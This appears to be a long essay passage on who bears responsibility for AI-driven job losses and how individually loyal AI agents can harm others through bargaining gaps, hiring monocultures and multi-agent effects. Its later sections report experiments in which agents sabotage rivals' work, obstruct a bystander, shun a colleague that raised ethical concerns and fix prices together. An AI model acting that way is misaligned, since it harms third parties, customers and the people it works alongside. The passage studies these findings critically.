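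The conflicts are easier to manage if each consideration guides a different part of the work. Power is a sensible guide to who should act first, and privilege to who should pay. Interest shows whose views should shape the plan, and collective ability shows which organisations could carry it out. For example, a legislature could set up a training scheme and fund it by taxing those who gained. The firms' existing associations could find the training places, and Lena and Martin could help decide what the scheme teaches. Young did not divide the work like this, and people would still disagree about the size of each share.

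### Whether taking part is what matters

Gunnemyr thinks Young was wrong about who has a duty to change an unjust process. He argues that taking part in the process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having that duty.

He argues that it isn't necessary, using McKeown's example of teenage girls whose parents sell them to brothels in Thailand, where debt keeps them captive. People who have never bought sex, profited from the trade or otherwise helped it, but could do a lot to stop it without much sacrifice, surely ought to do so. Similarly, activists who oppose the trade in rhino horn don't buy it, and nobody thinks this leaves them with no reason to protest. In Lena's city, the person best able to help might be a retired judge who uses no AI and owns no shares, but whom all the partners trust to chair a meeting.

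McKeown answers that everyone takes part in the world economy and so is connected to every injustice within it. Gunnemyr finds this unconvincing, because it implies that someone acquires a duty to girls in Thailand by buying bread at the local supermarket. It also leaves out injustices in places that the world economy doesn't reach.

He points to a further oddity in Young's view. As he reads them, all four of her considerations concern an agent's capacity to bring about change. It would be strange if capacity largely determined how much someone should do, but had no bearing on whether she should do anything. (Guljar reads privilege differently, as an unearned advantage that creates a special responsibility.)

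Taking part is not sufficient either. Small children wear clothes from sweatshops, and so do single parents who work several badly paid jobs. Gunnemyr distinguishes people with an excuse from people with something more important to do. A garment worker who would face harassment and destitution if she joined a union has an excuse. Another could endure these consequences herself, but her children need her wages. She has a duty to help change the industry, but her duty to her children outweighs it.

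Gunnemyr instead proposes five grounds for the duty: helping to cause the injustice, being morally at fault for it, benefiting from it, being able to reduce it, and having community ties with its victims. Most people who take part meet at least one of these, which is why taking part itself seems to create the duty.

Omar's pension shows the advantage of this approach. If the fund sold its AI shares after they rose, he would no longer take part as a shareholder, but he would still have his $2,000. It is unclear whether he would still have a duty as an investor on Young's view, but he might have one on Gunnemyr's because he benefited.

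The drawback of accepting more grounds for responsibility is that more people have duties. If being able to help were enough, Omar could be responsible for nearly every injustice he reads about. Young required a connection to the injustice partly because she thought such a view ignored our special obligations. Gunnemyr answers that these duties are reasons that other duties can outweigh. That is sensible, but Omar would still have many duties to weigh against each other.

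### What happens when someone does nothing

Suppose a ministry has had a duty since 2024 to plan for displaced office workers, and by the end of 2026 it has done nothing. Young held that we may criticise an agent for this but shouldn't blame it. Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, thought this made no sense. She argued that someone who ought to take up a responsibility and doesn't is guilty of that failure once the time for acting has passed. The philosophers Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli made a related complaint, that Young's model leads to inconsistent judgements of the same conduct at different times.

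Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, defends Young against the charge of inconsistency. The sentence "tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday, without contradiction. Young could have meant a kind of responsibility that likewise applies only from the present onwards.

This saves the model from contradiction but has an unacceptable result, because the ministry would begin every year with a clean record, however many years it had already wasted. Gunnemyr points out that Young could have accepted Nussbaum's objection without giving up much. A new chief executive isn't at fault for the losses she inherits, but people can blame her if she ignores them. Similarly, the ministry's duty to plan need not come from any earlier fault, but the ministry can still be at fault for neglecting it. McKeown's class of avoidable injustices depends on the same idea.

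It is harder to say when the neglect begins, because Young gave people a lot of freedom over how to meet this responsibility. Gunnemyr compares this responsibility to a parent's duty to see that her children learn to swim. The parent can choose how and when, but she has failed in the duty if she is still choosing a swimming class when her children leave home.

Guljar treats Nussbaum's objection mainly as a worry about motivation. He replies that publicity and organised pressure can move agents who feel no guilt, citing the campaign against sweatshops. He may be right, but the passage Smyth quotes from Nussbaum concerns what follows from saying that someone ought to act, whatever her motive.

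### Whether anyone would be moved to act

Smyth objects that the model asks people to do without the feelings that make them act. He imagines telling kind homeowners in Sandy's city that they contribute to her homelessness, that nobody blames them, and that they should join others to change things. He expects them to feel ashamed anyway, or to protect themselves from shame by insisting that their part is tiny.

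Smyth thinks compassion and guilt come together, so if the homeowners do come to care about Sandy, they will also feel bad later about having done nothing for her. He cites research in which nurses who were more prone to guilt arising from empathy were also more vulnerable to burnout. He adds that Young's model leaves no room for pride, because she discouraged praise for the past as well as blame. If the homeowners got cheap flats built, they would want to feel proud of it.

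Young also argued that people respond to an accusation by defending themselves and looking for somebody else to accuse, which is easy when thousands of others contributed. Guljar supports her with research linking guilt and shame to denial and blame-shifting.

These claims are compatible. Accusing the partners of ruining Lena's career would probably make them defensive, partly because the accusation would be unfair. Telling them that they could help, and that people will think less of them if they don't, is different. Once we accept Nussbaum's point, we have no reason to discourage guilt about neglecting the duty or pride in carrying it out. Nobody in this debate has tested either kind of appeal on employers, so we shouldn't be very confident about which works better.

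Smyth would rather appeal to integrity. Many people can't bear to be part of an unjust system, even if someone else could easily take their place. This feeling can motivate people, but it may lead them to act in ways that don't help. Omar might move his pension out of AI shares and feel that he had done his part, but another investor would buy the shares and Lena would be no better off.

Guljar thinks structural injustice sometimes justifies coercion as well. He proposes "transformative sanctions", which aim to change a structure instead of giving wrongdoers what they deserve. His example is a 2013 case in which a federal court found that the New York police had stopped and searched people in ways that violated their constitutional rights. The court ordered the department to change its training and supervision instead of jailing individual officers.

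The order is a good example of a useful remedy, but the police department had broken the law, so this isn't a good case of injustice without a culprit. It doesn't show that a court may impose similar orders on a firm that followed the rules. Guljar also requires a sanction to pass a test on each of Young's four considerations, and his test for interest is whether the victims have organised and made demands. Rejected job applicants seldom do this, because they don't know one another and most hope to find work soon.

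### Acting through one's job

Barry and Ferracioli also called Young's guidance "intolerably vague". Guljar replies that no formula could tell everybody what to do about a structural injustice, and that the four considerations at least direct people to the right questions. A union member worried about exploited workers might reason that she has little power as a shopper, but that she benefits from low prices and belongs to an organisation that can act. She should therefore back a campaign led by the workers. This reasoning is more helpful to someone who already has a union than to Omar.

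The philosopher Robin Zheng gave a more definite answer in 2018. Everybody has social roles, and other people have expectations of whoever holds them. As Wong quotes her, a role-ideal is a person's own "interpretation of how she could best satisfy the expectations" that make up a role. Zheng thinks people should work against injustice by trying to live up to these ideals, using the resources that come with their roles. A careers adviser at Lena's college doesn't need a theory of justice to see that a good adviser would find out which firms still train beginners, and her job gives her the telephone numbers she needs to do it.

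Some roles do damage, however. A managing partner may sincerely believe that being good at her job means cutting every cost she can. Zheng didn't think a theory of responsibility should judge between roles, but Wong does, and he adds three principles. The more a role helps keep an injustice going, the less weight a person should give that role, and sometimes she should reject it altogether. The more a role enables her to reduce the injustice, the more she should use it. And the more her roles allow her to worsen or reduce the injustice, the greater her responsibility.

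The first two principles conflict for the people with the most influence. A managing partner keeps the injustice going by closing junior posts, but she is better placed than almost anyone to reopen them. If she resigned on principle, her successor might close the rest. She should usually stay and use her position. Wong seems to agree, since he assigns executives many tasks.

Wong wants companies to move staff whose work AI can do into other jobs in the same firm, pay for retraining, and work with schools to offer internships and job shadowing. Companies could also provide counselling for people who have lost their jobs. He thinks schools and universities, including private ones, should teach skills that are hard to automate. In his view, teachers share the responsibility because the institutions they work for help shape what society regards as valuable work.

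The duties of companies are more convincing, because an employer knows which of its jobs are about to go and has other jobs to offer. Counselling may help with the loneliness of unemployment, but it doesn't replace lost income. The advice to schools is harder to act on, because Wong cites a 2018 book that recommends creativity and data literacy, and AI systems can now write text and analyse data. A college would do better to review its courses every year than to rely on a list of safe skills.

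Wong accepts that these duties could be too demanding for teachers and middle managers. He therefore says that nobody has to give up personally or morally important commitments, though more can be asked of the rich. People also have no duty to do what isn't feasible for them. A teacher might rewrite one course but needn't give up her evenings for years, while a wealthy partner could pay for a trainee out of her own share of the profits.

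### Whom AI specialists hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks, one of which was inequality and unemployment. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings, read one another's anonymous reasons and can then revise them. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The rating combined how far an actor ought to take the lead, had the skills and resources to help, and contributed to the harm.

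Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings for most of them. People affected by AI, such as consumers and employees, mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them highly vulnerable. One expert wrote that they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk", which is also a fair objection to giving Martin the heaviest duty.

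These overall ratings are a poor guide to job losses. A developer can change a model to make it less useful for cyberattacks, but no change to the model determines how many beginners a law firm hires. Saeri and colleagues themselves argue that technical safeguards can't remove the economic forces behind risks such as inequality and unemployment. They assign these problems to competition policy, labour protection and similar measures.

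There is a good case for moving some of the duty for job losses from the companies that supply AI to those that adopt it, because an employer controls its own jobs and can see whom it is about to displace. The experts gave organisations that deploy AI moderate to high responsibility across many risks.

The ratings also leave out who gains. They cover causal contribution and something like what Young calls power, but nothing like what she calls privilege. The experts gave comparatively low ratings to companies that supply data and computing power, but might have rated them higher if they had considered profits.

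Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely moral, so more data wouldn't resolve it. Their panel was also made up of AI risk specialists, 79 per cent of them from Europe or North America. The panel's agreement is useful evidence of who has the means to act, but much weaker evidence of who owes Lena something.

### Duties across borders

Young thought that duties of justice come before political institutions, whereas many philosophers have held that these duties apply only among people who share a state. In her view, people need political institutions because they already depend on one another and can harm one another. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, so it would be odd if its responsibilities ended at the US border.

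The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a London law firm used to send documents to a company in Manila, whose staff reviewed them for a few dollars an hour, and now uses AI software instead. The reviewers lose their work through much the same process that closed Lena's profession to her. If their loss is unjust, the law firm and its software supplier share a duty to them on Young's account. They also share a duty on Gunnemyr's account, because both contributed to the loss and gained from it.

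The power to act crosses borders less easily. The Philippine legislature has little power over a developer in California, and the reviewers cannot vote in American elections. Young noted that poor countries also compete for investment by keeping taxes low and regulation light, which limits what they can do for their own workers. Saeri and colleagues observe that most current legislation applies within countries, and Wong confines his account to advanced economies.

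The companies are therefore often in the best position to act first. The London firm could give the company in Manila a year's notice and put some of its savings towards retraining the reviewers, and neither would require a treaty.

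## What happens when each AI system serves its own user well

The software that now reviews the London law firm's documents does what the firm wants, so it is well aligned to its principal. But testing how well one system serves one firm reveals little about aggregate deployment, which is the use of many AI systems, or many copies of one, across a market or society. Even if every system serves its user as intended, people can lose because someone else's system bargains better than theirs, because a system helping somebody else gets in their way, or because many employers' systems misjudge them in the same way.

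### A market with stronger and weaker agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. (An AI agent carries out tasks for someone instead of only answering questions.) Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without checking with anyone.

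Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and the same goods. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned about this only afterwards. They actually exchanged goods for only one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000.

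Because 161 items sold in at least two of the markets, Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, which is a lot when the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku.

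The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. A middle average could hide complaints, since the ratings of a buyer and a seller who both felt cheated might cancel out. But people were also about equally satisfied with the two models' deals. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

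Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on its chance of selling or on the prices it got. Sellers who gave that instruction did get about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews.

The participants were volunteers from Anthropic's staff, trading small things with colleagues, so the results may not carry over to rents or salaries. The agents also chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have done better partly by finding better opportunities.

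### Why loyal agents can still produce unequal results

Nothing in these results suggests that Haiku was disloyal. Suppose the bike's seller would accept anything over $30 and the buyer would pay up to $70. Any price in between leaves both better off, and together they gain $40. At $38 the seller gets $8 of that, and at $65 she gets $35. Both agents can do their best for their own users, but every extra dollar for one user comes from the other. Both agents would pass a test of loyalty at either price.

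Whether the seller with Haiku has suffered a loss depends on the baseline. She is $8 better off than if she had kept the bike, but $27 worse off than she would have been with the stronger agent.

The same figures suggest why people may feel forced to pay for better agents. If the seller upgrades from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68. If the buyer then upgrades too, the price falls by $2.45, leaving it only 23 cents above where it started. Each has a reason to pay up to about $2.50 a deal for the stronger model, but if both do, most of the money goes to the company that sells it. Similarly, in the automation model, what is profitable for each of the ten firms leaves them all worse off. Upgrading still creates some value if stronger agents also find worthwhile deals that weaker ones miss.

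A more capable model doesn't always negotiate the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer with private information about demand agreed on a quantity and a payment with a seller. The more capable model tended to get the larger share of the gains when both came from the same company, but not reliably when they came from different companies. Alibaba's best model kept 27 per cent of the gains when selling to the other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48 per cent.

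Instructions also mattered more than in Anthropic's market. The prompts' instructions about how patient to be had by far the largest influence on who gained. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never did. A person with a weak agent may therefore need protection from very bad deals more than from slightly unequal ones.

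Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that people can also differ in whether they have an agent at all and in how many they can run. They argue that an advantage in agents differs from owning a better computer, because agents compete directly with one another, and running many at once is more like directing a workforce than using a tool. But they also think widely available agents could narrow existing gaps. Sandy could never have afforded a lawyer to negotiate her deposit, so even a mediocre agent might help her, though her landlord has a better one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is more troubling than the kinds we already have. For Sandy, the answer depends on whether agents increase or reduce her landlord's existing advantage.

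### When helping one person gets in another's way

An AI system can also harm people it never deals with. Suppose some applicants in Lena's city have agents that apply for every junior post within a minute after it appears, and each firm stops reading after 200 applications. By the time Lena sees an advertisement, the firm already has 200. The agents have served their users well, and nobody meant to shut her out.

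In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of effect in a simple simulation. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal, and a new one appears when they reach it. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, and its training neither rewards nor penalises it for what happens to the bystander.

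To measure the bystander's influence, the study uses a quantity called empowerment:

E = I(A; S)

Here A is what the bystander does, S is the situation three steps later, and I is mutual information, or how much you learn about one from knowing the other. If four equally likely moves lead to four different squares, the bystander has 2 bits of influence. If boxes block the way so that the bystander can reach only two squares, with two moves leading to each, it has 1 bit. If it ends up in the same place whatever it does, it has 0 bits.

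Yang and colleagues added up this influence over time, giving later steps slightly less weight. They counted a layout as a case of disempowerment if the bystander's total was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They tested four kinds of assistant on 100 random layouts each, training each kind either to keep the user's options open or to get the user to its goal.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts where the bystander loses influence: trained to keep the user's options open | Trained to get the user to its goal |
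|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. Assistants that could freeze the bystander tended to do so when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect the goal-directed assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other kind of training assumed the bystander would move randomly, which gave the assistant less reason to stop it.

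The study also proves a condition under which the bystander must lose. Call an action a trade-off if it gives the user more influence and the bystander less. The bystander is worse off overall if

extra trade-offs × smallest loss from each > largest possible gain from everything else.

Suppose an assistant makes ten more trade-offs than a random assistant would, each takes at least 0.2 bits from the bystander, and everything else restores at most 1.5 bits. The bystander then has a net loss of at least 0.5 bits. Bottlenecks create opportunities for such trade-offs, because closing a passage can help one person by keeping another out. Meeting rooms, appointment slots and the first 200 places in a pile of applications are also bottlenecks.

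The range from 27 to 96 per cent measures how often the bystander lost some influence, not how much it lost. Even an assistant that affected the bystander only by accident would help it in some layouts and hinder it in others, so a figure near 50 per cent is not alarming by itself. The 96 per cent figure is alarming, although few real assistants can freeze people.

The choice of a random assistant as the baseline also matters. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left it there because moving the box would not have helped the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. With no assistant, the bystander would have stayed trapped, so in this case the trained assistant failed to help but did no harm. The study shows that loyal help can harm bystanders, and that the harm depends on the assistant's goal. We can't infer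 from a grid of 25 squares how often this happens in an office or a labour market.

### Ten employers with the same hiring software

Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good applicants. If the ten programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a good applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same program, it rejects the same people each time, so one good applicant in five is rejected everywhere.

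With a million good applicants, there are two million wrongful rejections either way. Independent programs spread them so widely that probably nobody receives all ten. The shared program wrongly rejects 200,000 people all ten times and none of the other 800,000. An employer that checked its own software would find a 20 per cent error rate in both cases.

The programs don't have to be identical for this to happen. Suppose they share one flaw that makes them all reject the same 5 per cent of good applicants, and their other mistakes are independent. Each program still wrongly rejects 20 per cent, but one good applicant in twenty is now rejected by all of them, instead of one in ten million.

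*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenisation. It measures the pattern by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent, so that strict employers don't automatically score worse. For ten employers using the same program, the ratio is almost two million.

Employers can also lose from sharing a program. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared program can lead to worse decisions overall even if it is more accurate than the one each employer would otherwise use, because separate judgements can together contain more information. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's moral objection that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair to them even when the decisions are accurate on the whole.

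### What studies of hiring have found

The best evidence from actual applications comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants by having them play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined the company's recommendations on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for exactly ten posts, the software rejected 4 per cent for all ten. It rejected about 42 per cent of applications on average. If its decisions had been independent, at that average rate it would have rejected about one person in 6,000 for all ten.

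Only 522 people applied for exactly ten posts, so 4 per cent is about 21 people. The figures for four applications are more reliable because more than 35,000 people made that many. Ten per cent of them failed every time, compared with about 3 per cent expected at the average rate.

Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicant quality, so these people may not have been good applicants. Even excellent recruiters deciding independently should repeatedly reject someone unsuited to a kind of work. The study compared its results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and the rejections looked independent. But the researchers had designed those applications to be about equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons for employers to agree. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of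 the pattern is due to the shared vendor.

Most of pymetrics' clients also had their own versions of the software. When the company ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. Some would still have had to apply very widely to find a model that accepted them.

Buying from different vendors may not help much either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that language models often make the same mistakes, and that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more. In one of their simulations, 20 employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the choices had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

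The training that turns a language model into a useful assistant seems to increase this agreement. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten models on invented applicants before and after such training. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Most of the increase probably came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what an employer wants. But the trained models also marked down older applicants, and excluded 20.1 per cent of them in this way, compared with 14.5 per cent of younger ones.

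### Whether shared software leaves more people without work

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the example of the ten employers is misleading. The example assumes that each employer can hire everyone who passes, so independent programs in effect create more jobs. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether or not the employers share a program. Even with a shared program, a candidate turned down by one employer can be hired by another, because once the first employer has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the next employer's list.

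They add that human recruiters make similar mistakes, such as overrating attractive people and underrating those with foreign accents, so replacing shared software with people would not make the mistakes independent. A single program may also be easier to check for discrimination than ninety different ones.

In simulations by Kim and colleagues, people who found jobs got ones they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. But applying to more employers helped less. With a shared model, someone who applied to 30 employers was only about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. This hurts Lena, who has sent eighty applications, but it also reduces the advantage of people whose agents can send hundreds.

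Hedden and Raghavan are right that shared software needn't raise unemployment when the number of jobs is fixed. But that number may not be fixed in Lena's city, where a law firm that dislikes every applicant's score can leave the post empty and give the work to AI. A program that misjudges beginners could therefore lead firms to hire fewer of them.

It also matters whether the same people lose out each year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that shared software makes this more likely, because any decent program would respond to new qualifications and recent work. That is reassuring for an experienced worker who has had a bad year, but Lena can't get recent work until somebody hires her, so a program that wrongly rejects her now may keep rejecting her.

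### Why the same system for everyone would not be enough

Giving everyone the same excellent AI system would close much of the gap between bargainers, since neither side would have the better agent. It would help bystanders less. Lena's agent could then apply within a minute too, but if 400 agents did so, 200 applications would still go unread. It would also make correlated mistakes worse, because every employer would misjudge the same people.

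Some of these losses are also much harder to detect than others. The bike's owner could find out that she sold it too cheaply by looking up the prices of similar bikes. An employer can't tell from its own records that the good applicants it turns away are being rejected everywhere else too. A vendor that screens applicants for 156 employers can check this, so if it never does, it has a much weaker excuse for not knowing than its clients do.

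## Whether AI systems can be made to take account of everyone else

If serving each user well can leave other people worse off, developers could train AI systems to consider those people too. Großmann doubts that this would be enough, because alignment "does not compose", meaning that well-aligned systems need not behave well as a group. If developers have to test the group separately, their tests of each system never guaranteed that releasing many of them would be safe. Aligning the group raises the same problem again, because the group then has to deal with other groups, and with people and institutions that change in response to it.

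### What the experiments show

One of the main studies behind this claim is Shen, Zhu and colleagues' *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). They gave the same twelve tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. Ten tasks required a business proposal, including one for downsizing a company. The other two required software, such as a news recommender for a site where false stories drew more readers.

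The teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Shen and colleagues rated the ethics of the proposals from 1 to 7 by how well they fitted Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents scored 2.9 points higher, and still 2.3 points higher after cases where an agent refused the task were removed. In the teams, a manager agent split up the work, and agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections ignored the ethical side. When an agent raised a concern, the others sometimes stopped emailing that agent. A firm that asks a team of agents to plan job cuts may therefore never see a warning that a single agent would have given.

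But the gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the business proposals and almost disappeared in a hospital task, though it stayed the same in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for OpenAI's models. The agents in the study shared one client and one goal, so we can't conclude much from the study about ten advisers working for ten rivals.

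Großmann also quotes Anthropic's remark, in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents naturally produces coordination. Anthropic describes giving three copies of a model conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals' work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the oldest models ended by force or never settled. Agents that made peace often asked a human to decide between them, which rival firms could not do because they have no common boss.

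An agent that sabotages its colleagues clearly wasn't perfectly aligned to begin with, and Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies shows that the individual agents were.

The ten-firm case shows this without an experiment, provided "aligned" means serving one's principal. Each adviser that recommends automating 66.5 per cent of jobs is giving its firm the most profitable advice, yet all ten firms would earn more if they all automated 35 per cent. More loyal or more intelligent advisers would recommend the same figure. If "aligned" instead means good for everyone affected, the example doesn't show this, because an adviser that ignored the workers wouldn't count as aligned. Under that definition, someone still has to specify what an adviser that considered everyone would recommend.

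### What developers' own rules say about jobs

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that Anthropic tries to train into Claude. They compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. They ask Claude to weigh how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect, whether it would happen anyway, and whether Claude would cause it directly.

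Financial and societal harms count under the constitution, but its lists of harms, values to weigh and absolute prohibitions don't mention jobs, wages or economic inequality. Its general factors give no clear answer for the ten firms. The harm is certain, and thousands of people lose income, but the firms make the final decision and could get the same advice elsewhere. Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, but they give building better products as an example of a fair way to gain power, and they would probably consider cutting costs with AI fair too.

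Shen and colleagues drew six criteria from OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec. These cover absolute limits, lawful conduct, discrimination, privacy, creators' rights and autonomy, but not employment. A University of Oxford commentary notes that Anthropic's 2023 constitution referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the 2026 version doesn't mention human rights by name. The declaration includes a right to protection against unemployment. Restoring the reference might make a model more attentive to people like Martin, but it wouldn't specify how many jobs a firm should automate.

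Askell and colleagues do consider combined effects when they discuss opinions. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could influence society far more than one person doing the same. The same reasoning applies to advice about staffing.

### Refusing, warning and recommending less

Suppose a firm asks its AI adviser how many jobs to automate. Refusing to answer would probably make little difference, because the firm could ask another adviser or hire a consultant. Refusal makes more sense for weapons, where the harm is grave and few others can help. Askell and colleagues think unhelpful answers have real downsides, and they don't want Claude to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

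In the model, warning firms about the total number of jobs lost would be useless, because they already foresee it. A warning about something the firm can cheaply change is more promising. Suppose again that spending $4,000 per displaced worker on notice and retraining would leave each of them $10,000 a year better off. For 665 workers, this costs the firm $2.66 million, and they gain $6.65 million a year between them. Given what its rivals do, the firm makes about $11 million a year from its own automation, so it could easily afford the scheme. A manager who hadn't thought of it might agree, and an AI system could mention it once without lecturing.

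The adviser could also recommend 35 per cent, which would save 315 jobs but cost the firm $2.48 million a year. If the adviser admits that 66.5 per cent is more profitable, the firm will probably choose that instead. Hiding this would deceive the client, which Askell and colleagues rule out because they want Claude to be open about any help it withholds. A firm that discovered the deception would also replace the adviser, and the 315 jobs would be lost anyway.

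### Choosing one reply for everyone who asks

Askell and colleagues describe Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices." They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and look for the best reply to all of them. Their example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Claude can answer because most people who ask are curious or want to be safe, and the information is easy to find. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

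This exercise addresses uncertainty about who is asking. Each person who misuses the answer about chemicals does harm separately, so adding up the harm from 1,000 replies leads to the same verdict as estimating the expected harm of one. With the ten firms, the effect of each reply depends on the others. The best answer for any one firm is 66.5 per cent automation, but the best single answer to give all ten is 35 per cent. An adviser that considered the combined effect of its replies could recommend less automation out of loyalty to its clients, even if it gave no weight to the workers' interests.

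How much less depends on how many of the firms use it. If *m* of the ten firms follow the same adviser, the lost sales that its clients bear between them are *m* tenths of the total. Their joint profit is highest when each automates

α = (s − mℓ/10)/k.

With five clients this is (35,000 − 8,750)/50,000, or 52.5 per cent. The table's figures hold if clients follow the advice and all other firms automate 66.5 per cent. Gains are annual and measured against a world without automation.

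| Firms using the adviser | Its recommendation | Gain of each client | Gain of each other firm | Total jobs automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | $0.58 million | $0.58 million | 6,650 |
| 5 | 52.5% | $1.07 million | $1.81 million | 5,950 |
| 9 | 38.5% | $2.54 million | $4.99 million | 4,130 |
| 10 | 35% | $3.06 million | | 3,500 |

In the best case, all ten firms use the adviser, each earns $2.48 million more than it would with an adviser of its own, and 3,150 more people keep their jobs. But a firm that left would earn $4.99 million instead of $3.06 million, even after the adviser raised its recommendation to the other nine. In this example, a firm earns more by leaving whenever the adviser has four or more clients.

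The arrangement is even less stable if the system explains its advice honestly, because a firm that understands the advice can see that it would gain by ignoring it. The policy would work only if the firms let the system decide for them or never learned the reason for its advice.

Another practical problem is that one conversation doesn't show a model what other firms are asking. The model might predict that copies of itself will give the same answer, since copies do behave alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of a project the same name. But copies can act alike and still choose badly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time.

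When the agents did cooperate, it was at somebody else's expense. Anthropic had between three and eight of them sell goods with the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without one, by watching a public list.

A shared adviser that holds automation down to 35 per cent does something similar, because customers pay about $55 million a year more than they would at 66.5 per cent. Under competition law, the adviser might well count as a way for rivals to collude. Askell and colleagues want Claude to resist abuses of power, and one of the examples they give it to follow is an employee who refuses to violate antitrust law.

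### Principles that come from a fair process

An adviser that considered everyone would also have to decide whose interests come first. As a group, the owners do best if the firms automate 35 per cent of the 10,000 jobs. The workers would prefer that they automate none, and the customers, who save $17,500 a year for every job automated, would prefer that they automate all of them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, without having to discover which moral principles are true. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling returned to this idea in a 2025 paper, proposing that AI systems follow principles produced by a fair process. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, reports that Gabriel and Keeling treat alignment as an arrangement among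 the AI system, its user, its developer and society. On a view like this, an AI adviser can be misaligned even if its client is happy with it.

Ideally, such a process would include owners, staff, customers and people looking for work, and its results would apply to every adviser on the market, so no firm could escape them by switching advisers. The participants might agree, for instance, that any adviser helping to plan more than fifty job cuts must set out what notice and retraining would cost. A rule like that is easy to follow and doesn't require an AI system to decide what a just economy looks like.

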